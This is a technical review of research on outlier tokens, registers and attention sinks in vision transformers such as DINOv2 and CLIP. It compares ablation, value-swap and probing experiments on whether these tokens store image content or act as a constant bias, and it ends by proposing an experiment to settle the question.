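Researchers have to fit a probe for each question, but a multimodal language model already translates image tokens into words. *To Sink or Not to Sink* (Luo, Fan and colleagues, 2025) uses one such model, LLaVA-7B, to examine the outliers of its CLIP encoder. Most of the encoder's tokens have norms below 60, but typically three to five per image exceed 100.

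Luo's group passed the image tokens through the language model while blocking attention to them, so that no content could pass between them, and recorded the words the model predicted from each token. On 300 pictures of cats and 300 of people, the high-norm tokens mostly produced words for the main object, while the other tokens did this much less often. This is good evidence of image-specific content, because the group did not train a classifier to extract it. The high-norm tokens also had a constant part, since inside the language model they always had large values in dimensions 982, 2494 and 3263, regardless of the image or the question.

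The group tested when this content is useful by giving the language model either only the high-norm tokens or only the others, on 600 image-question pairs. The high-norm tokens alone worked well for general questions about simple pictures. For questions about details in complex pictures, leaving them out improved the answers. A few tokens can evidently summarize an image, but they can also interfere with answering questions about its details.

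The summary seems to add little when the rest of the image is available. Luo's group moved the high-norm tokens to the front of the sequence, where all later image tokens could attend to them. Across four models, this raised the average score on four benchmarks by 0.02 to 0.42 points. Training a separate connector for the high-norm tokens brought larger gains, such as from 68.5 to 70.8 on science questions in a 3-billion-parameter model, but it also added parameters.

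Jiang's group went further and withheld the summary, using a test-time register that it never passed to the language model. Its LLaVA model kept its average benchmark score. The patches that would have become outliers now had ordinary tokens, which may have partly made up for the missing summary.

### Swapping registers in image generation

If only the constant part of a register matters, a register from any other image should work equally well. Hong and colleagues tested this in image generation, using a frozen decoder that turns 32 tokens into a picture. Their method, RegToken, selects the channels most active on DINOv2's outliers in a source image, collects their content in one vector, and mixes the closest entry in the decoder's vocabulary into the first token. They then adjusted only that token to fit a text prompt.

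The score is FID, which measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real ones, so lower is better.

| Inserted vector | Source image | FID |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 21.2 |
| Random vector | none | 22.5 |
| Plain test-time register | same | 21.5 |
| [CLS] | same | 20.5 |
| Trained register | same | 20.4 |
| RegToken | same | 20.1 |
| RegToken | different, same class | 20.6 |
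| RegToken | random | 21.1 |

Inserting a RegToken from a random image improves the score by only 0.1 over inserting nothing. Taking the RegToken from an image of the same class adds another 0.5, and taking it from the same image adds a further 0.5. If these differences are taken at face value, nearly all the benefit depends on which image the RegToken comes from, and about half depends on details that other images of the class do not share.

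These differences are small, however, and may be noise. Hong and colleagues report that the decoder scores 21.2 without an inserted vector in their DINOv2 comparison and 21.7 in their OpenCLIP comparison, although it uses neither model in that case. If repeated runs can differ by 0.5, the swaps are weak evidence. The plain test-time register also did worse than no vector at all, so the benefit depends on how RegToken selects and combines the activations. It is also unclear whether RegToken's content differs from that of [CLS], since blending some [CLS] into it changed the score only from 20.1 to 20.0.

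Hong and colleagues believe that registers mainly encode smooth properties of a scene, such as lighting and layout. They base this on a frequency analysis across the dimensions of the token's vector rather than across the image. The results correlate only weakly with how smooth the images are (0.19 to 0.22 for DINOv2 and 0.11 to 0.14 for OpenCLIP).

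## Whether the network uses what the tokens carry

A linear probe can extract an image's class from an outlier token, but later layers may never do so. In one attention head, token $s$ contributes

$$a_{is}\,W_OW_V\,\mathrm{LN}(x_s)$$

to token $i$, where $a_{is}$ is the attention weight and $W_V$ and $W_O$ are the value and output projections. A probe can read any direction of $x_s$, whereas other tokens receive only what $W_V$ lets through. If the image-specific part of an outlier lies in directions that $W_V$ maps to zero, it never leaves the token. It could also reach [CLS] but repeat what [CLS] already contains, and then losing it would change nothing.

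Intervening on the network as it runs can test whether it uses the information in outlier tokens. Replacing an outlier with one from another image is more informative than deleting it, because the replacement preserves the part that is constant across images.

### Silencing the outliers and moving them

Silencing the register neurons in OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 reduced its zero-shot ImageNet accuracy by about a fifth, and adding a fixed key and value to each attention head restored it. Jiang's group found that accuracy did not drop when they moved the outliers to an added token instead. It stayed at 71.3% in ViT-B/16 and at 76.4% in the larger ViT-L/14. OpenCLIP therefore needs an outlier or a substitute for one, but the outlier doesn't have to be on an image patch.

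The two main views are that the outlier tokens serve as memory and that they act as a bias. Both predict that moving the outliers into an added token does no harm, since an added token can serve either purpose. Only the success of using a fixed key and value instead favours the bias view.

The group's test with misleading text concerns local content. Moving outliers onto the written words protected CLIP from the text as well as painting over the words did, although moving the outliers changed only about 0.02% of the neurons and the paint covered about 10% of the image. Earlier layers could have copied information about the words to other patches before the outliers formed, but evidently they did not copy enough to affect the result.

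Both views can explain this loss of local content. New content could have overwritten it, as the storage hypothesis holds, or a huge constant could have made it negligible after the next normalization.

### Why deleting a token proves little

The drop after silencing may also occur because silencing puts the network in an unfamiliar internal state, as with the deleted memory tokens in machine translation. *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers* (Parodi, Matelsky and Segado, 2026) examines this problem in DINOv2 and DINOv3 models with four registers.

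They replaced all the registers after every block with zeros, their averages over 5,000 images, random noise of the same mean and variance, or registers from other images. The table gives the results for ViT-S. Classification is the accuracy of a linear probe on [CLS] over a subset of ImageNet, and segmentation is the score of a linear probe on the patches of PASCAL VOC 2012.

| Registers replaced with | DINOv2, classification | DINOv2, segmentation | DINOv3, classification | DINOv3, segmentation |
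|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (unaltered) | 67.3 | 71.3 | 62.0 | 78.5 |
| Zeros | 48.4 | 61.7 | 25.4 | 47.6 |
| Averages | 67.0 | 71.6 | 62.1 | 78.6 |
| Noise | 67.0 | 71.5 | 62.0 | 78.6 |
| Other images' registers | 67.8 | 71.2 | 62.0 | 78.6 |

Replacing the registers with zeros does great damage, but replacing them with registers from another image does none. Probes could recover the class from individual registers, so the network does not need this information even though it is readable. In the last layer, the registers still received 17.9% of the [CLS] token's attention in DINOv2 and 29.1% in DINOv3, so attention to a token does not show that the network uses the information in it.

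The replacements changed the patch vectors in DINOv2, where cosine similarity with the original values fell to between 0.95 and 0.96, compared with 0.605 after zeroing. In DINOv3, the similarity stayed at 0.998 or higher, so the replacements barely changed the patch vectors.

For comparison, Parodi and colleagues replaced [CLS] with its average, and accuracy fell to 0.1%, which is chance for 1,000 classes. This comparison is weaker than it looks because the classifier reads the final [CLS] vector, and accuracy has to fall to chance when that vector is the same for every image.

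The results also held for ViT-B, but DINOv2 doesn't develop outliers at either size, so registers may do less in these models than in larger ones. The closest evidence for a larger model comes from Mingjie Sun's group, which replaced the registers in the giant DINOv2 with their averages and found that accuracy didn't change.

Varma and colleagues applied sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a vector as a sum of a few learned features, to tokens from layer 8 of DINOv2 ViT-S. Removing the five most active features reduced the similarity of the network's representations to the originals by 48.17% for registers and by 0.31% for high-norm patch tokens. The damage done by unfamiliar vectors may also explain this difference.

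Removing the five *least* active register features did almost the same damage, 47.05%, so what those features encode can hardly be the reason. The autoencoder's reconstructions of registers had a cosine similarity of only about 0.63 to the originals, so swapping in any reconstruction may have done most of the damage. The small effect for patch tokens is also weak evidence about outliers, since this model has no real ones.

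Varma's group found that replacing one register with an average had almost no effect, while replacing two changed the representations drastically. Parodi's group replaced all four registers in a model of the same type and size without seeing such a change. These results remain hard to reconcile, though the groups may have computed or inserted the averages differently.

### No-op sinks and broadcast sinks

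Fesser and colleagues give the most detailed account of what attention to these tokens does. They distinguish two computations that can produce the same attention map. In a no-op sink, many tokens attend to a token whose value vector is near zero, so the head leaves them almost unchanged. In a broadcast sink, they attend to a token whose value vector is of ordinary size, so the head adds roughly the same vector to all of them.

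Two measurements distinguish the cases. One is the length of the sink's value vector divided by the typical length for other tokens in that head. The other is the stable rank of the head's update. If the rows of $U$ are the vectors that the head adds to each token, and $\sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots$ are the singular values of $U$, the stable rank is

$$\mathrm{sr}(U)=\frac{\|U\|_F^2}{\|U\|_2^2}=\frac{\sum_i\sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2}.$$

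The updates (3, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 0) are multiples of one vector, so their stable rank is 1. The updates (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a stable rank of 2. When nearly all attention goes to token $s$, the update for each token $i$ is close to $a_{is}v_s$, so the stable rank of the updates is close to 1.

A lemma explains why a strong no-op sink must have a small value vector. Suppose that every token in some group gives at least $1-\epsilon$ of its attention to $s$, and that the head's output for each of them is no longer than $\delta$. If $V_{\max}$ is the length of the longest value vector, then

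$$\|v_s\|\le\frac{\delta+\epsilon V_{\max}}{1-\epsilon}.$$

The other tokens can cancel at most $\epsilon V_{\max}$ of the sink's contribution. With $V_{\max}=10$, $\delta=0.1$ and 99% of the attention on the sink, the sink's value vector can be no longer than about 0.2. If the sink gets all the attention and the output is exactly zero, its value vector must be zero. But if the sink gets only half the attention, the limit rises to 10.2 and rules out nothing. The lemma is therefore useful only for sinks that take almost all the attention.

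Neither measurement can show whether a broadcast sink acts as a memory. The stable rank compares tokens within one image, so it is close to 1 whether the sink broadcasts a vector that describes that image or a nonzero bias that is the same in every image.

### A test case with a known message

Fesser's group trained small networks on two artificial tasks before turning to large models. In one task, attention had to leave some of 32 random tokens unchanged and update the rest. The tokens that needed no update directed 99.29% of their attention to a sink whose value vector had a length of 0.063, compared with 7.872 for ordinary values. Setting the sink's value to zero did not change the error, but replacing it with an ordinary value raised the error from 0.019 to 0.500.

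In the other task, a two-layer network had to find a particular token in each sequence and add a transformed copy of it to every token. It learned to do this through a broadcast sink. When the group replaced the sink's second-layer value with the sink's value from another sequence, all the outputs shifted towards that sequence's content. The shift had a cosine similarity of 0.944 with the change expected from a perfect transfer.

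This control shows that when the sink carries a message, swapping a value between inputs can reveal that the message is there and which message it is. The [CLS] replacement lacks this kind of control.

### Value swaps in trained vision transformers

In DINOv2 ViT-g, sinks in early to middle layers mostly had value vectors less than a fifth of the normal length, so they were no-op sinks. Sinks in deeper layers had value vectors of normal length and updates with a stable rank of about 1, so they were broadcast sinks. OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L also had both kinds. In DINOv2 ViT-g with registers, the registers took over most of the sinks' attention. Most register sinks were no-ops, and a smaller group were broadcast sinks.

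Some of these sinks are not outlier tokens. Many of the no-op sinks may be [CLS], the strongest sink in the early layers, while outlier patches are more likely to be among the broadcast sinks in deeper layers. CLIP ViT-L/14 seems to differ. Lu's group found that its outliers have unusually small value vectors once they form.

Fesser's group then changed the sinks' values, or blocked attention to them, and measured how much the patch representations in the last layer changed.

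| Change | No-op sinks | Broadcast sinks |
|---|---|---|
| Set the value to zero | little effect | large effect |
| Use the head's mean sink value | little effect | much smaller than with an ordinary value |
| Use a sink's value from another image | little effect | much smaller than with an ordinary value |
| Use an ordinary token's value | large effect | large effect |
| Block attention to the sink | large effect | large effect |

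The no-op results are expected if the head uses the sink to avoid an update. Removing the sink's value changes little because the value is almost zero, but replacing it with an ordinary value would affect every token that attends to the sink. Blocking attention to the sink has a similar effect because the attention moves to ordinary tokens.

Setting the values of broadcast sinks to zero changes the patches considerably, so these sinks do contribute something. But a value from another image was a fairly good substitute, which one would not expect if the contribution described the image. Fesser and colleagues conclude that even the broadcast contributions are largely the same across images in the heads they tested, which favours the bias view over storage.

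However, the size of the change is an insensitive measure of whether the network uses image-specific content. The earlier estimate, based on the angles between outliers, was that only about 7% of an outlier's length varies between images. If the value vectors are similar, swapping them would change little even if the network made full use of the part that varies. The test in the artificial task avoided this problem by measuring whether the output moved towards the other sequence's content. The same test in DINOv2 would measure whether [CLS] starts to resemble the [CLS] of the image that supplied the value.

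### Training with another way to do nothing

Bondarenko's group had found that extreme activations shrink when attention heads have another way to do nothing. To test whether no-op sinks disappear too, Fesser's group trained ViT-L models on ImageNet with LeJEPA, a self-supervised method. One model had gated attention, with a separate gate for each coordinate of the attention output. Two others had a "global pathway", which combines all the tokens into one vector and adds it to every token without using a position in the sequence. In these two models, a penalty discouraged attention from making the same update to every token.

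After 50 epochs of training, the group counted attention sinks in 1,984 images. A head had a sink if at least 90% of tokens placed at least half their attention weight on the same token. They classed the sink as a no-op if the length of its value vector was at most 0.2 times the mean for the other tokens, and as a broadcast if it was at least 0.5 times that mean.

| Model | No-op sinks per image | Broadcast sinks per image | Sinks on [CLS] per image | ImageNet accuracy |
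|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.34 | 60.2% |
| Gated attention | 0.00 | 3.80 | 2.02 | 61.0% |
| Global pathway and penalty | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 54.9% |
| Gated, with global pathway and penalty | 0.03 | 0.53 | 0.08 | 60.6% |

Gating removed the no-op sinks but increased the number of broadcast sinks about 40-fold. Adding the pathway and penalty to the gated model then removed 86% of its broadcast sinks. This suggests that doing nothing and adding a shared vector are separate functions, and that a network can perform either one without sinks if it has another mechanism for it.

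In the same study, gating also reduced high token norms. If broadcasting caused the high norms, one would expect the opposite. The result fits better with the argument from Bondarenko's group that extreme activations help attention heads do nothing.

The appendix weakens the first half of the finding. Under a stricter rule, which requires *every* token to give the sink at least half its attention, the standard model had only 0.02 no-op sinks per image, so gating had almost none to remove. Broadcast sinks still increased under this rule, from 0.02 to 1.56 per image.

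The looser rule also counts sinks that only partly suppress a head's update. For example, a sink that takes half the attention and has a value vector of zero may only halve the update.

The numbers are small in any case, since 3.80 sinks per image is about 1% of the 368 heads counted (16 in each of 23 layers). Each model was trained only once, and those with a global pathway also started with a different scaling of their blocks' outputs. Most importantly, three quarters of the standard model's sinks were on [CLS], which leaves about one patch sink for every nine images. The experiment is therefore better evidence about attention sinks in general than about outlier patches.

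### What [CLS] takes up at the end

On the storage view, [CLS] eventually retrieves the information the outliers have gathered. Lappe and Giese looked for this retrieval in the last layer of four DINOv2 models with registers, from ViT-S to ViT-g. They computed the attention output of [CLS] using only patches or only registers, and compared each result with the unaltered output.

The comparison used centred kernel alignment, which is 1 when two sets of vectors have the same pattern of similarities between images. This measure first subtracts the average over all images, so a contribution that is the same for every image does not affect it. In ViT-S and ViT-B, patches alone reproduced the unaltered output almost perfectly. In ViT-g, patches alone reproduced it poorly, and registers alone did better. For one image, the patch-only output was almost perpendicular to the full output, with a cosine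 similarity of −0.0092.

Classification gave a similar result. The two researchers trained a classifier on the full output for one image per ImageNet class and tested it on outputs computed from patches alone. The classifier performed poorly for ViT-L and ViT-g. In large models, the information [CLS] receives in the last layer evidently depends on the image and comes largely through the registers.

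This favours storage, but the information may not have been stored in the registers. The weight that each attention head gives to each register when updating [CLS] depends on the query, which is computed from what [CLS] already contains. ViT-g has 24 heads and four registers, so there are 96 such weights, and they could make the output differ between images even if the registers were identical for every image. Repeating the comparison with the registers fixed at their averages would show how much of the effect remains.

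The comparison also leaves out the residual connection, through which [CLS] keeps its previous vector. Lappe and Giese measured this contribution separately in the original DINOv2 models without registers. In the three smaller models, [CLS] changed sharply in the last layer. In ViT-g, where outliers are clearest, the residual contribution was much longer than the contribution from the patches, and [CLS] was already very similar to its final value one layer earlier. Any important retrieval in ViT-g would therefore have to happen in the two dozen or so layers between the appearance of the outliers and the last layer.

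### Networks with fewer outliers

*Artifacts and Attention Sinks* tests late retrieval more directly. In CLIP ViT-L/14, Lu's group masked the sink tokens in the last layers only, and the model became slightly better at matching images with captions. If [CLS] were collecting useful information from the sinks at that stage, masking them should have made the model worse at this. The group concludes that sinks in late layers slightly hinder [CLS] in gathering information.

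The result supports the no-op view for the end of the network, but it does not suggest that the model could do without sinks. When the group masked the outliers while they were forming, other tokens took their place, and the group considers this concentration of attention essential for good features. Late masking also does not rule out storage in the middle layers, because [CLS] could have collected the stored information before the masking began.

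The repaired DINOv2 ViT-g from *SINDER* has fewer outliers throughout. Wang and colleagues report that its ImageNet accuracy fell from 86.53% to 86.29% with a linear classifier, and from 83.53% to 83.51% when each image was classified using the most similar training images. These small changes suggest that classification does not depend on having many outliers. Segmentation on ADE20k improved from 48.83 to 51.11, which fits the evidence that outliers lose local content.

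The network may still depend on having at least one outlier. The repair can leave one or two per layer in place, which would be enough to hold a bias or a compact summary. The network also had 30,000 training images to adapt on, and could have moved the outliers' function to [CLS] or ordinary patches. The result is therefore mainly evidence against the idea that each outlier stores something different and indispensable.

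### An experiment that could decide

The best test would replace the outliers in one image with outliers from another, using DINOv2 ViT-g without registers. After every layer from about layer 15 on, researchers would overwrite each outlier in the image under study with the other image's average outlier from the same layer. They would have to do this after every layer because an outlier replaced only once could collect information about the image under study again. The outlier positions would stay the same, so the network would lose no additional patches.

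If the bias view is right, swapping outlier tokens between images should leave the final [CLS] vector almost unchanged. If the storage view is right, [CLS] should become less accurate and shift towards the image that supplied the outliers. As a control, inserting ordinary patch tokens from that image at positions without outliers would show how much of such a shift any foreign token can cause.

ImageNet accuracy should not be the only measure, since [CLS] may have collected the main object's class before layer 15. Average colour, lighting and blur would be better properties to test, because the work on registers suggests that the outliers hold this kind of information. If only these properties transferred with the exchanged outliers, the network would be using the outliers as a memory that the usual classification tests cannot detect.
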